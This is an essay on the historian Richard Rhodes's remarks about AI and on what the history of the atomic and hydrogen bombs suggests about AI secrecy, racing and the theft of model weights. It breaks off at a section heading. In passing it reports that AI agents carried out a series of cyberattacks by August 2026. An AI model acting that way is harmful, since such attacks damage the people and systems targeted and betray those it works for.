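# Richard Rhodes on what nuclear weapons history teaches about AI

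## Who is Richard Rhodes, and what has he said about AI?

Richard Rhodes (born 4 July 1937) is an American historian and journalist, best known for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a 900-page account of nuclear physics, the people who used it to build a weapon, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many people who build artificial intelligence have read the book as a guide to their own situation. Rhodes himself has said little about AI. His comments come from interviews between 2023 and 2026, and not all of them are easy to reconcile.

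Rhodes grew up in and around Kansas City. His mother killed herself when he was a year old, and he spent his teens at a boys' home with a working farm after his brother went to the police about their stepmother's abuse. He went to Yale on a scholarship, then made his living mostly from magazine journalism and published four novels, none of which sold well. "I'm not a scientist, but I'm certainly an explainer of science," he told the broadcaster Clay Jenkinson (2024), in *#1600 A Conversation with Richard Rhodes*. He began researching the atomic bomb while many of its makers were still alive and interviewed them, but he found that decades of retelling had jumbled their facts, so he relied on documents. His book on the bomb won the Pulitzer Prize and the National Book Award. He continued the history in *Dark Sun* (1995), on the hydrogen bomb and Soviet espionage, and *Arsenals of Folly* (2007),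 on the Cold War arms race. *Energy: A Human History* (2018) covers subjects such as coal, oil and electric light, and his views on AI seem to draw at least as much on that book as on the ones about bombs.

### The physics and the project

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split in two, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, they start a chain reaction, in which the number of splittings can double with each generation. Rhodes says a city-destroying explosion takes about 80 generations. After 80 doublings, roughly 10^24 nuclei split in a single generation, and all the uranium split up to that point weighs a little under a kilogram.

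A bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain its chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the useful isotope, uranium-235, and plutonium must be made in a reactor, so most of the work of making a bomb is getting the material. The Manhattan Project, the secret United States programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on this. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first test explosion followed in July 1945.

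### A cult book in the laboratories

In the May 2023 podcast episode *Richard Rhodes*, Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes that his book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had become "a cult classic in AI" and that people in the field had recommended it to him. *The Atlantic* and *WIRED* also wrote about the book's following in AI that year, and that following has lasted. The employee book club at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes and his wife travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to the club, The Information reported in August 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Rhodes has never met, counts the book among his favourites. Amodei has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and then pressed hard for human control over it, at one stage urging his colleagues to keep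 their results secret.

Patel told Rhodes what these readers see in the book. The story opens with scattered scientific hints, and AI researchers had a similar hint when they discovered that neural networks could learn almost anything. Physicists who had the numbers for fission could then work out that a bomb was possible years before anyone had built one. AI researchers have scaling laws, which describe how larger models trained on more data improve at a predictable rate, and they can extrapolate from these to something like human intelligence. Both stories also involve a small, odd group of people who understand that they are doing something historic while nearly everybody else is looking elsewhere. Patel said AI researchers must think of themselves as being on about page 400.

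Amodei sees himself in Szilard, but Patel compared Szilard to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever helped build the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and expected early on that much larger networks would achieve much more. A person can resemble Szilard by foreseeing a technology or by trying to restrain it.

Other readers have drawn different lessons from the book. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) infers from it that a new technical feat gets exponentially cheaper with time, and so goes from impossible to inevitable. The Manhattan Project was expensive, it argues, because the Americans were in a hurry and started when a bomb was barely possible. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita asks why people at AI companies keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. Tallarita looked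 in Rhodes's book for the physicists' reasons, found them very similar to those AI developers give now, and concluded that someone will almost certainly build superintelligence if it can be built. Both lessons are inferences from Rhodes's history, and Rhodes has drawn neither of them about AI.

### What Rhodes has said, from 2023 to 2026

When Patel asked Rhodes whether he knew about his AI readers, Rhodes answered "No." He told Patel they must talk later about unintended consequences, a phrase he thought might be the title of his next book.

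When they came back to AI about two hours into the conversation, Rhodes made his strongest statement on the subject. He had little doubt that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He said it was scaring a lot of people, while a lot of others were refusing to face it. He thought laws should certainly restrict it, and said governments had tried this with nuclear weapons and had "some success". He added that people had no idea what was coming.

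The unintended consequences Rhodes had in mind were those of the bomb. Governments pursued it because they expected it to magnify their power. In his view it limited their power instead, because war between the largest states became too dangerous to fight, and it left everyone under a standing threat. He told Patel that he had been thinking about AI while he talked about this and could see how it fitted, but he didn't explain how. The natural reading is that the people who build AI are probably wrong about what it will do, and that they could be wrong in either direction.

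He doesn't expect scientists to do much better, though AI researchers love his book for its far-sighted physicists. When Patel asked why some physicists had forecast the bomb so well and others so badly, Rhodes replied that the scientists he had known cared about the cutting edge, had little interest in history or the future, and maybe weren't the best people for forecasting.

Patel put only one AI danger to Rhodes in any detail, and Rhodes didn't really answer it. Rhodes had passed on a biologist's reassurance that a laboratory is very unlikely to come up with a worse germ than nature, which has had millions of years to try out the worst combinations. Patel brought up AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts how proteins fold, and the worry that someone could use such tools to find a more infectious smallpox. Rhodes responded with the history of smallpox eradication and the secret Soviet weapons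 laboratory that kept working after it. That history is evidence that states will hide such work, but it has no bearing on whether AI makes the search easier. The biologist's reassurance is also weak. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and a germ that quickly kills its hosts often spreads badly, so the worst germ in nature may be far from the worst one possible.

Patel also asked what he makes of people who call for "a Manhattan Project" for some cause or other. Rhodes thought the comparison wrong for most problems; people had used it for cancer, for this, for that. The wartime project was a special case. Its basic science was already in hand, and what remained was a vast piece of engineering with Nobel-class physicists as the engineers. The government ran it in secret and would jail anyone who talked. Nobody was founding a startup and looking for investors. (Rhodes added that the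 secret never got out, which can't be quite right, since in the same conversation he describes the bomb drawings that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union.)

The engineering in the Manhattan Project required a good deal of invention. Rhodes told Jenkinson that the plutonium from the big reactors contained an unwanted isotope. The original design fired one piece of metal into another down a gun barrel, and even at 3,000 feet per second the pieces would have met too slowly, so the bomb would have fizzled. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, almost resigned over it. Then he reorganised the whole laboratory around a different method, which used shaped explosive charges, and his staff had to invent much of the technology. But they knew what had to happen inside the nucleus, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of intelligence. Most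 AI developers also work for companies with investors. Rhodes wasn't talking about AI when he drew these limits, so applying them to AI is an inference, but today's AI industry probably wouldn't count as a Manhattan Project by his test.

In mid-2023, in *Richard Rhodes*, Joseph Walker asked Rhodes where the analogy between the bomb and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, holds and where it breaks down. Rhodes, who said he had thought about AI "a little", saw the obvious analogy as the moral panic over new means of communication, and didn't discuss the bomb in his answer. Sociologists use "moral panic" for outsized public alarm about some group or habit; Rhodes uses it for the recurring fear that a new technology will ruin society. He said people had feared that novels would corrupt young women, that films were evil and that comic books would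 rot your brain. In the early 1950s a psychiatrist testified in Congress that comics made readers violent, after which nervous publishers cleaned them up and, as Rhodes recalls with some feeling, ruined them. Television and video games later caused similar alarm, and he thought AI was now doing the same. He expected people to settle down eventually, as they more or less had with the others.

Rhodes's comparison with comic books treats AI as a medium, something that puts words and pictures in front of people. That was a reasonable view in 2023, and it fits the one experiment with AI that he mentioned. He had asked a program for a thousand words on a nuclear subject, then for the same in the style of Richard Rhodes, and got back a "gassy" summary that he hoped he would never write. But Amodei's fears are mostly about systems that can act on their own. Comic books can't, so their history offers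 little guidance on those fears.

Rhodes did have a longer-term worry of his own. As the artificial becomes harder to tell from the real, he expected "a world where lies and truths are no longer distinguishable". He recalled an Arthur C. Clarke story in which children learn to communicate by thought, so that nobody can lie any more, and he thought people were heading for the reverse. For now, somebody usually spots a fake and tells others, but he expected that to become increasingly hard and had no idea what would happen then. He raised this alarm within a few minutes of describing alarm about new media as moral panic. Perhaps he would say that his own is better founded, and it may well be, but judging that requires examining the particular danger, because the label "moral panic" doesn't distinguish well-founded alarms from unfounded ones.

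Rhodes next touched on the subject in March 2024, when he told Jenkinson that people deal with new technologies by surrounding them with laws, traditions and structures until they have some kind of control. With nuclear weapons, he was sorry to say, "we're still way far away from that". Ten months earlier he had said that efforts to control them had achieved some success. The difference is probably one of emphasis, since he had already told Patel in 2023 that some countries had recently come to think they could fight a conventional war protected by their nuclear weapons. By 2024 he was calling this malignant deterrence, and he saw it in Vladimir Putin's war in Ukraine.

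By August 2026, when a reporter from The Information visited him in Seattle, Rhodes was emphasising the panic that new technologies cause. The AI wave gave him déjà vu, because the first thing he notices with any new technology is a general sense that it is going to destroy the world. When people in 17th-century Britain began burning coal, preachers called it the "devil's excrement", and people later protested against the motor car too. Every technology has a dark side and a bright side, he said, and "we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls" until it becomes a human artefact. He had offered Anthropic's staff a similar perspective at the book club. It was probably not what they expected from their favourite atomic historian, given that Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25%. Rhodes, then 89, was writing a comic novel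 in which stupid robots take over the world and the only people left are children, who are bright.

### Can AI be transformative and the alarm still be a panic?

A person could consistently think that AI will be transformative and that most of the present alarm about it is a moral panic, because the first term describes the size of a technology's effects and the second describes the quality of the public reaction. Electricity changed nearly everything, and Rhodes found records of householders who didn't want the new bulbs in the house because they were too bright.

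Rhodes's comparisons conflict on how much people should fear AI. In May 2023 he compared it to nuclear weapons, which he knows better than almost anyone. He has never called fear of those weapons a panic, and he describes them as a sword of Damocles. He told Patel that the odds of someone setting one off in anger within 50 years were probably above 10%, which was high enough with millions of lives at stake. If AI really is at least as transformative as nuclear weapons, a good deal of fear seems about right, and his remark that "people have no idea what's coming" suggests that they fear it too little. But when he compares AI to past panics, a list that includes novels, coal and cars but not nuclear weapons, he suggests that they fear it too much.

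He may have changed his mind between 2023 and 2026, but the panic theme already appears in the Walker interview, only weeks after Patel's. More likely he was responding to each audience. Patel was looking for parallels between AI and the Manhattan Project in an interview mostly about the bomb. The book club's members believe they are living through a turning point in history, and a historian might well want to temper that belief. Neither remark is a worked-out position, and quoting only one, as enthusiasts on either side easily could, leaves out part of his view.

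### The argument from past panics

Rhodes has never set the panic argument out step by step. Put together from the interviews, it runs something like this:

1. People met earlier technologies with fears that proved excessive.
2. Society built controls around those technologies in time to keep the harm tolerable.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.

So today's fears are probably excessive too, and the controls will probably catch up.

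Rhodes's best example of serious people overestimating the risk of catastrophe is the overpopulation scare of the 1960s, which he described to Walker. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and many educated people believed him. Then birth rates fell, because more children survived and more women went to school, and demographers now expect the world's population to level off.

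Coal is a much worse example. The preachers may have had poor reasons, but people who worried about coal in 1650 were partly right. Coal smoke later killed thousands of Londoners in a few days in December 1952, and coal is a main cause of global heating, which Rhodes himself regards as one of the two great problems facing the world. Any list of past scares also has a selection problem. If a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to list it, so the list will look reassuring whichever examples are chosen.

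Suppose, though, that Rhodes is right and people raise the alarm at every new technology. What follows? The odds that a technology is dangerous, once you have heard the alarm, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(alarm | dangerous) / P(alarm | harmless)

If people panic every time, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and you learn almost nothing from the alarm. That's a fair reason to ignore a lot of headlines. But it leaves the odds where they were, and the panic argument works only if they go down.

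It also matters who is alarmed. Walker asked whether the people most excited about a technology are often the most worried too, and Rhodes thought that in general they are not: inventors love what they have made, and the opponents are people who see a threat to something they value. By that rule Amodei is an anomaly. So was Szilard. When alarm comes from the people who are building the thing, it departs from the usual pattern, and it should count for more than a sermon about coal. (A cynic would reply that it flatters AI companies to think their product could end the world. That lowers the weight somewhat, but hardly to nothing.)

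Rhodes, who compares AI with the car, says controls arrive "slowly". Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, the United States government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and controls on cars are still far from complete. Gary Rivlin, who wrote a book on the AI business, also likes to compare AI with the car, but in WBHM's *'AI Valley' author worries there's 'so much power in the hands of few people'* he includes the 30,000 to 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States in the comparison. Rhodes's model of technical change allows plenty of time for slow learning. He takes it from Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist who found that a new source of energy needs about 50 years to win a tenth of the market and about 50 more to win half. Those figures come from pipelines, mines and power stations, whose owners fight to protect their investments in the old system. Software faces far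 less of this resistance, and if AI spreads in years, controls that take decades will come too late.

Controls on coal and cars could wait because people could make mistakes and try again. Investigators studied fatal car crashes and later models had seat belts, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act after smog killed thousands. Amodei and others like him worry about an AI failure that would leave nobody able to fix it, and three centuries of learning from coal offer no comfort about a failure of that kind.

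The best reply on Rhodes's behalf uses nuclear war, an example he left off his list. An all-out nuclear war would allow no second try either, yet governments learned from near misses. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up hotlines and regular military contacts. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, and it frightened them into starting to adopt similar measures. If AI fails in small ways before it fails in large ones, people can use the small failures to develop controls. Some small failures have already happened, including a series of cyberattacks that AI agents had carried out by August 2026. The Information's reporter took the attacks as a sign that Amodei and his staff might be right to worry.

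Much then depends on whether small failures come before the big one and resemble it enough for people to learn from them. The nuclear record gives some reason to hope they will, but less than it might seem, because a near miss is partly luck. Speaking of nuclear bombs, Rhodes told Patel that every machine malfunctions sooner or later.

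## Could scientists have held back the bomb, and was the race with Germany real?

Rhodes expects society to get control of a technology after it arrives. Leo Szilard, the physicist Amodei identifies with, tried to control the bomb before anyone knew how to build one, by persuading other physicists not to publish.

In 1934 Szilard patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. A year later, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he was after money. Their doubts about the physics were reasonable, because his patent assumed a process in which one neutron goes in and more than one comes out, and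 nobody had seen such a process. The historian Alex Wellerstein called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" in an interview with Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). By December 1938 Szilard had given up and written to withdraw the patent, a few weeks before he heard that two chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

### The campaign of 1939

Whether a bomb was possible now depended on how many spare neutrons, if any, fission released. Szilard wanted to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if you may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. For Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, and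 for Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Much of the argument about AI is still between these two kinds of caution.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons too. He warned of bombs and said he might cable later to propose a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. So the French learned that they had a competitor and had no reason to think he would withhold his results. When no cable came, they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

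The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They posted their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he heard of the French note, he decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, since they would see his results and he wouldn't see theirs.

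Over the next few weeks, the effort came surprisingly close to success. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a practical scheme to Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb and thought the matter was already public, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. Only Joliot's group in Paris had yet to agree.

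Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. His group also wanted money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they might not get the money if others published first. They could also hardly believe that everyone would keep the pact. It was unprecedented, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics were promoting it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible. Even if everyone had kept the pact, secrets might have leaked from manuscripts circulating in four countries.

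So the French refused, and Columbia published as well. On 22 April Joliot's group reported about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. A week later, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission and the war office began a project.

### What secrecy achieved in 1940

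The failed campaign had at least got American physicists used to the idea of withholding results. In spring 1940 Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, could therefore serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret, and this time the head of the Columbia physics department took his side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new bomb material, the element now called plutonium. Turner asked whether he should hold the paper back, and Szilard persuaded him to do so.

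The secrecy had gaps, and a team at Berkeley published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, that same year. Berkeley chemists then found plutonium itself and submitted letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details weren't published until after the war, according to the review journal Inference (2021). Wellerstein told Grace that individuals censored themselves at first, then the physics journals took over, then civilian officials, and by 1943 the army was in charge. The people who began the secrecy had expected it to be temporary.

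In *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Rhodes argues that the silence on graphite came just in time to slow Germany down. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite, probably an impure sample, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. If Fermi had published his figure, Bothe would have had a strong reason to measure again. Instead, Germany turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and came almost entirely from one plant in Norway. The Allies sabotaged the plant, and Norwegians sank a ferry carrying its remaining stock. Rhodes told Walker that Germany never had enough heavy water for a reactor more than about half the necessary size.

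That seems plausible, but Ord points out that Soviet physicists published good figures for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would probably have received more attention. Still, graphite wasn't Germany's only problem. Its physicists mostly arranged their uranium in layers and tried the much better lattice only in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, concludes that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have made much difference (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Secrecy may well have kept Germany from building a working reactor, but it is much harder to argue that it kept Germany from building a bomb.

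The silence also drew attention to the work it was meant to hide. Georgi Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that the papers had stopped and the well-known names had disappeared. He concluded that the research had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. In the letter, which Windows on Theory quotes, he mocked the main argument against uranium, that it would be "too good" if the problem could be solved. Stalin approved a programme that year, but it remained small until Hiroshima. Flerov's influence on the decision is hard to measure because spies were also reporting on the Western work.

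Walker wondered why the Americans hadn't printed a few token papers as cover. Rhodes answered that the world was much less sophisticated then. The Americans made a similar mistake in 1945, when the government published an official account of the project and then cut one sentence from the second edition. The sentence was about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned which problem the Americans hoped to hide.

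Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was a single bit of information, whether a bomb was feasible at all. Governments hesitate to spend heavily on something that may never work. Physicists can keep a measurement secret by saying nothing about it, but their silence is some evidence that a bomb is feasible.

### Open discussion behind barbed wire

Paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer's argument, Rhodes told Patel that "science works by gift exchange." One scientist publishes a result and another uses it to go a little further. If you forbid scientists to talk, a discovery in one place never reaches the person who needs it in another.

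General Groves, by contrast, compartmentalized the Manhattan Project so that each worker knew just enough to do the job. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, women kept a needle within a set range on a dial without knowing that they were separating uranium. This was fine for operating machines, but Oppenheimer argued that it would cripple the design of the bomb, where nobody could say in advance who would need which fact. Groves reluctantly let the scientists at Los Alamos talk freely to one another, provided they did so behind barbed wire and far from everyone else.

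The wartime record mostly supports Oppenheimer. By Ord's account, the Americans went two years without considering a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would work, until the British told them about it. In 1941 the British sent over a report on how to build a bomb, and the chairman of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly across the Atlantic to find out what had happened to it. The Americans, in turn, corrected a British mistake about graphite, which the Germans had also made but had nobody to correct.

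Gift exchange is a reason for colleagues to share their work openly, and it is also why secrecy can hurt a rival, who has to work without what the others share. In practice, people have to decide where sharing should stop, and secrets will leak wherever they set that limit. Several people at Los Alamos were passing secrets to Moscow, and Ord guesses that an AI developer with equally good security would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. A company that planned to build very powerful AI first and then use its lead to make the AI safe might find that it had almost no lead. Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work.

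### The German bomb

The physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Werner Heisenberg and other first-rate physicists had stayed in Germany, and the German government took up the subject before the American government did. Britain and America had almost no spies who could tell them how far the German work had progressed. Rhodes told Patel that this uncertainty, more than anything else, was why the Americans pushed so hard.

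The fear of a German bomb was out of date by June 1942, when the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme. Its physicists expected to need three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Work on reactors continued on a small scale. Groves took over the Manhattan Project three months later, so the United States was not racing a full German programme at any point during its industrial effort.

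The Allies got firm evidence of this only in November 1944, when American investigators following the troops found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left the project. In his 1985 account, he says he asked to leave towards the end of 1944, once it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb and his reason for joining was gone. Rhodes mistakenly told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, on hearing of Germany's defeat. The earlier date makes his decision more striking, because Germany was still fighting and the first test was more than six months away. His superiors made him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

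Rhodes knows of nobody else who left for that reason. Rotblat thought most of the others stayed out of scientific curiosity, some to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some for fear of damaging their careers. When Walker put this to Rhodes, he called it "rather cruel". Rhodes had interviewed many of the senior people, and one of them had lost a brother in the Battle of the Bulge and from then on thought of each day's delay in terms of lives lost. Rhodes admitted that the physics interested them, but he thought their main aims were to beat Germany to the bomb and then to end the war.

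He may be right about their motives, but it's remarkable how easily the purpose changed. The scientists had joined to deter Hitler, and when that purpose disappeared there was already another, so almost nobody had to reconsider whether to build the bomb.

### Finding out whether there is a race

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that good and brilliant people rushed to build the bomb because they believed they were in a race. He thinks the main result was that nuclear weapons arrived sooner, perhaps by a decade. If they had come after Stalin's death in 1953, governments might have found them easier to control. Belfield worries that AI developers will likewise convince themselves that a rival, most likely China, is about to get there first. He argues that they should be highly confident the rival is rushing before they rush themselves.

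Rhodes told Patel that the more he looked at the sequence of events, the more he thought the bomb was "essentially inevitable". Once physicists had worked out the numbers for fission, every country with the necessary industry began to think about a weapon. But he added that the work might not have gone so fast without the war. Belfield's argument is about speed, so the two views are compatible.

Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who wrote the Windows on Theory essay, has a better objection. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He expects that a pause in AI would likewise make little long-term difference and might leave competitors closer together. That could happen, but Stalin put the full resources of the state behind his programme only after Hiroshima had shown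 that the bomb worked, so an American delay might have slowed the Soviets too.

Nobody could have followed Belfield's rule in 1941. If the physicists had waited until they were highly confident of a German sprint, they would have been betting heavily, with hardly any information, that Hitler didn't have one. Belfield grants that, given what they knew, they were arguably right to start. A more usable rule would be to spend heavily on finding out whether the rival is sprinting, and to decide beforehand what to do if it isn't. The Allies neglected the intelligence work, and apart from Rotblat hardly anyone seems to have thought about what to do if there was no German sprint.

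Judging a rival's progress may be easier with AI, at least in part. Training large models takes many chips, and Belfield suggests that outsiders could track where a rival's chips are and how it uses them. They could also follow government spending and watch whether leading researchers stop publishing, the sign Flerov spotted. In 2022, Belfield thought that research on how far the United States and its allies dominate the semiconductor supply chain had already reduced talk in Washington of a race with China. Nobody in 1942 had a comparable way to measure Heisenberg's project. The Allies knew that Germany wanted Norway's heavy water, from which they could infer that a programme existed but not that it was small.

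Counting chips, though, doesn't show how good a company's methods are, or whether a rival with fewer chips is trying hard to catch up. A lack of published research is also a weaker sign than it was in 1942, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

### When publishing helps to repair the danger

Some dangerous discoveries, unlike uranium fission, reveal a weakness that people can fix once they know about it. Suppose an AI company's models found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The company would face a problem like Szilard's, since anyone who learned the method could use it to attack. But cryptographers can replace a code once they know it is weak, so keeping quiet would also delay the repair.

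The company also couldn't count on being the only one to know about the weakness, because anyone with a good enough model might find it. Szilard had only a few laboratories to persuade, and Joliot's group still doubted that everyone would keep his pact.

If nobody were using the code yet, the company could publish the method for breaking it. But if banks and governments already relied on the code, publishing at once would give attackers the method before anyone could switch. A short silence would make sense while the people responsible prepared a replacement, but a long one would leave everyone else using the weak code. And if word got out that there was something to find, rivals wouldn't have to infer it from the silence, as Flerov did.

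## Why did the nuclear arms race grow so large, and did the bomb end world wars?

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. It was about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Rhodes, who covers what followed in *Dark Sun*, told Patel that Washington panicked. The Soviets had two million soldiers in Europe, and the Americans had relied on the bomb to balance them.

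### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Truman's military advisers wanted a bigger bomb. In a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", an atomic bomb sets off nuclear fusion, and designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. Rhodes puts the Hiroshima bomb on the same scale as the firebombing of Tokyo, but he thinks the hydrogen bomb was far beyond that scale. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, wrote that one Super could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

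The commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of mostly scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, they objected partly because nobody knew whether the Super would work, and trying to build it would take resources from fission bombs, which could already deter the Soviets. Six members added that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that nobody should ever produce such a bomb. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge might work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test its bomb and others would probably detect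 the explosion.

Edward Teller had wanted to build the Super since his time at Los Alamos. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years. He also thought that international control would be more stable if people knew the full danger. People at AI companies often make the argument about delay today.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He had asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build one, and when they said yes, he saw little more to discuss. Rhodes told Patel that the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs also played a part, but the dates make that unlikely. Fuchs confessed in London in the last week of January, and police arrested him two days after Truman's announcement. His exposure probably did more to speed up the program afterward, and in March Truman approved preparations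 to make the weapon in quantity.

Americans feared that Fuchs had given away the hydrogen bomb, but no working design existed yet. According to a 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Fuchs had reported on one meeting about the hydrogen bomb, and the ideas he passed on turned out to be misleading. The Americans found a workable design only in 1951, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the basic idea and Teller improved it.

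The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons, or 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear 400-kiloton bomb in August 1953 and a 1.6-megaton bomb, closer to the American design, in November 1955.

Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee was basically right. York, who had run the weapons laboratory that Teller helped to found, thought the American lead in fission bombs was large enough for the country to wait and still catch up if the Soviets went first. But waiting alone wouldn't have stopped the Soviets. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of their programme, turned to the hydrogen bomb as soon as his fission bomb had worked, months before Truman decided. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the 1953 bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a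 trick or for stupidity. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted was a better idea than restraint alone, because a test would have exposed a country that broke it. The pledge might well have failed, but Truman would have lost little by proposing it.

### What the spies were worth

When Patel asked how much longer the Soviets would have needed to build a bomb without spies, Rhodes said "Probably not any longer." Soviet physicists had told him that by 1947 they had a design that was half the weight of the American plutonium bomb and twice as powerful. But Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, insisted on a copy of the American bomb because he knew it worked.

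That is weak evidence for a Soviet bomb without spies, because Fuchs had described the American design in detail in June 1945, and the physicists had two years to improve on it. *Dark Sun* also gives espionage a much larger role than Rhodes's answer does. The Virginian-Pilot's 1995 review said the spies in the book gave Stalin's physicists everything they needed to duplicate the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), on Holloway's research, reports best estimates that the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without American secrets. A 1994 Federation of American Scientists newsletter mentions estimates that espionage saved about two years. It seems more believable that spying saved the Soviets two or three years than that it saved them none.

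Spying didn't help more than that because design was only part of the job. Holloway said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviets didn't know where they would get their uranium. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Trouble at the first plutonium reactor delayed the project by about a year, and Kurchatov had originally hoped to finish in 1947. Spies could save the physicists from false starts. Fuchs told them that reactor plutonium splits spontaneously before they had any to measure, which gave them early warning of the problem that had almost made Oppenheimer resign.

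*Notes on Dark Sun*, written for AI readers, argues that *Dark Sun* applies to the present more than *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* does, because secrets are again leaking from the leading laboratories and computing is again a bottleneck. Stealing an AI model could help a rival more than Fuchs's drawings helped the Soviets. The drawings were useless without plutonium, but someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, has the finished product and can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. They can also see at once that it works, whereas Beria suspected for years that the British and American secrets were a trap. Stolen training methods are closer to what Fuchs supplied, since they save time mainly for a rival that already has plenty of compute. A company that guards its methods might hope to delay rivals by a year or two, about as much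 time as spying saved the Soviets. If someone steals its weights, it could lose its whole lead at once, at least until it trains a better model.

### Why 60 bombs for Moscow?

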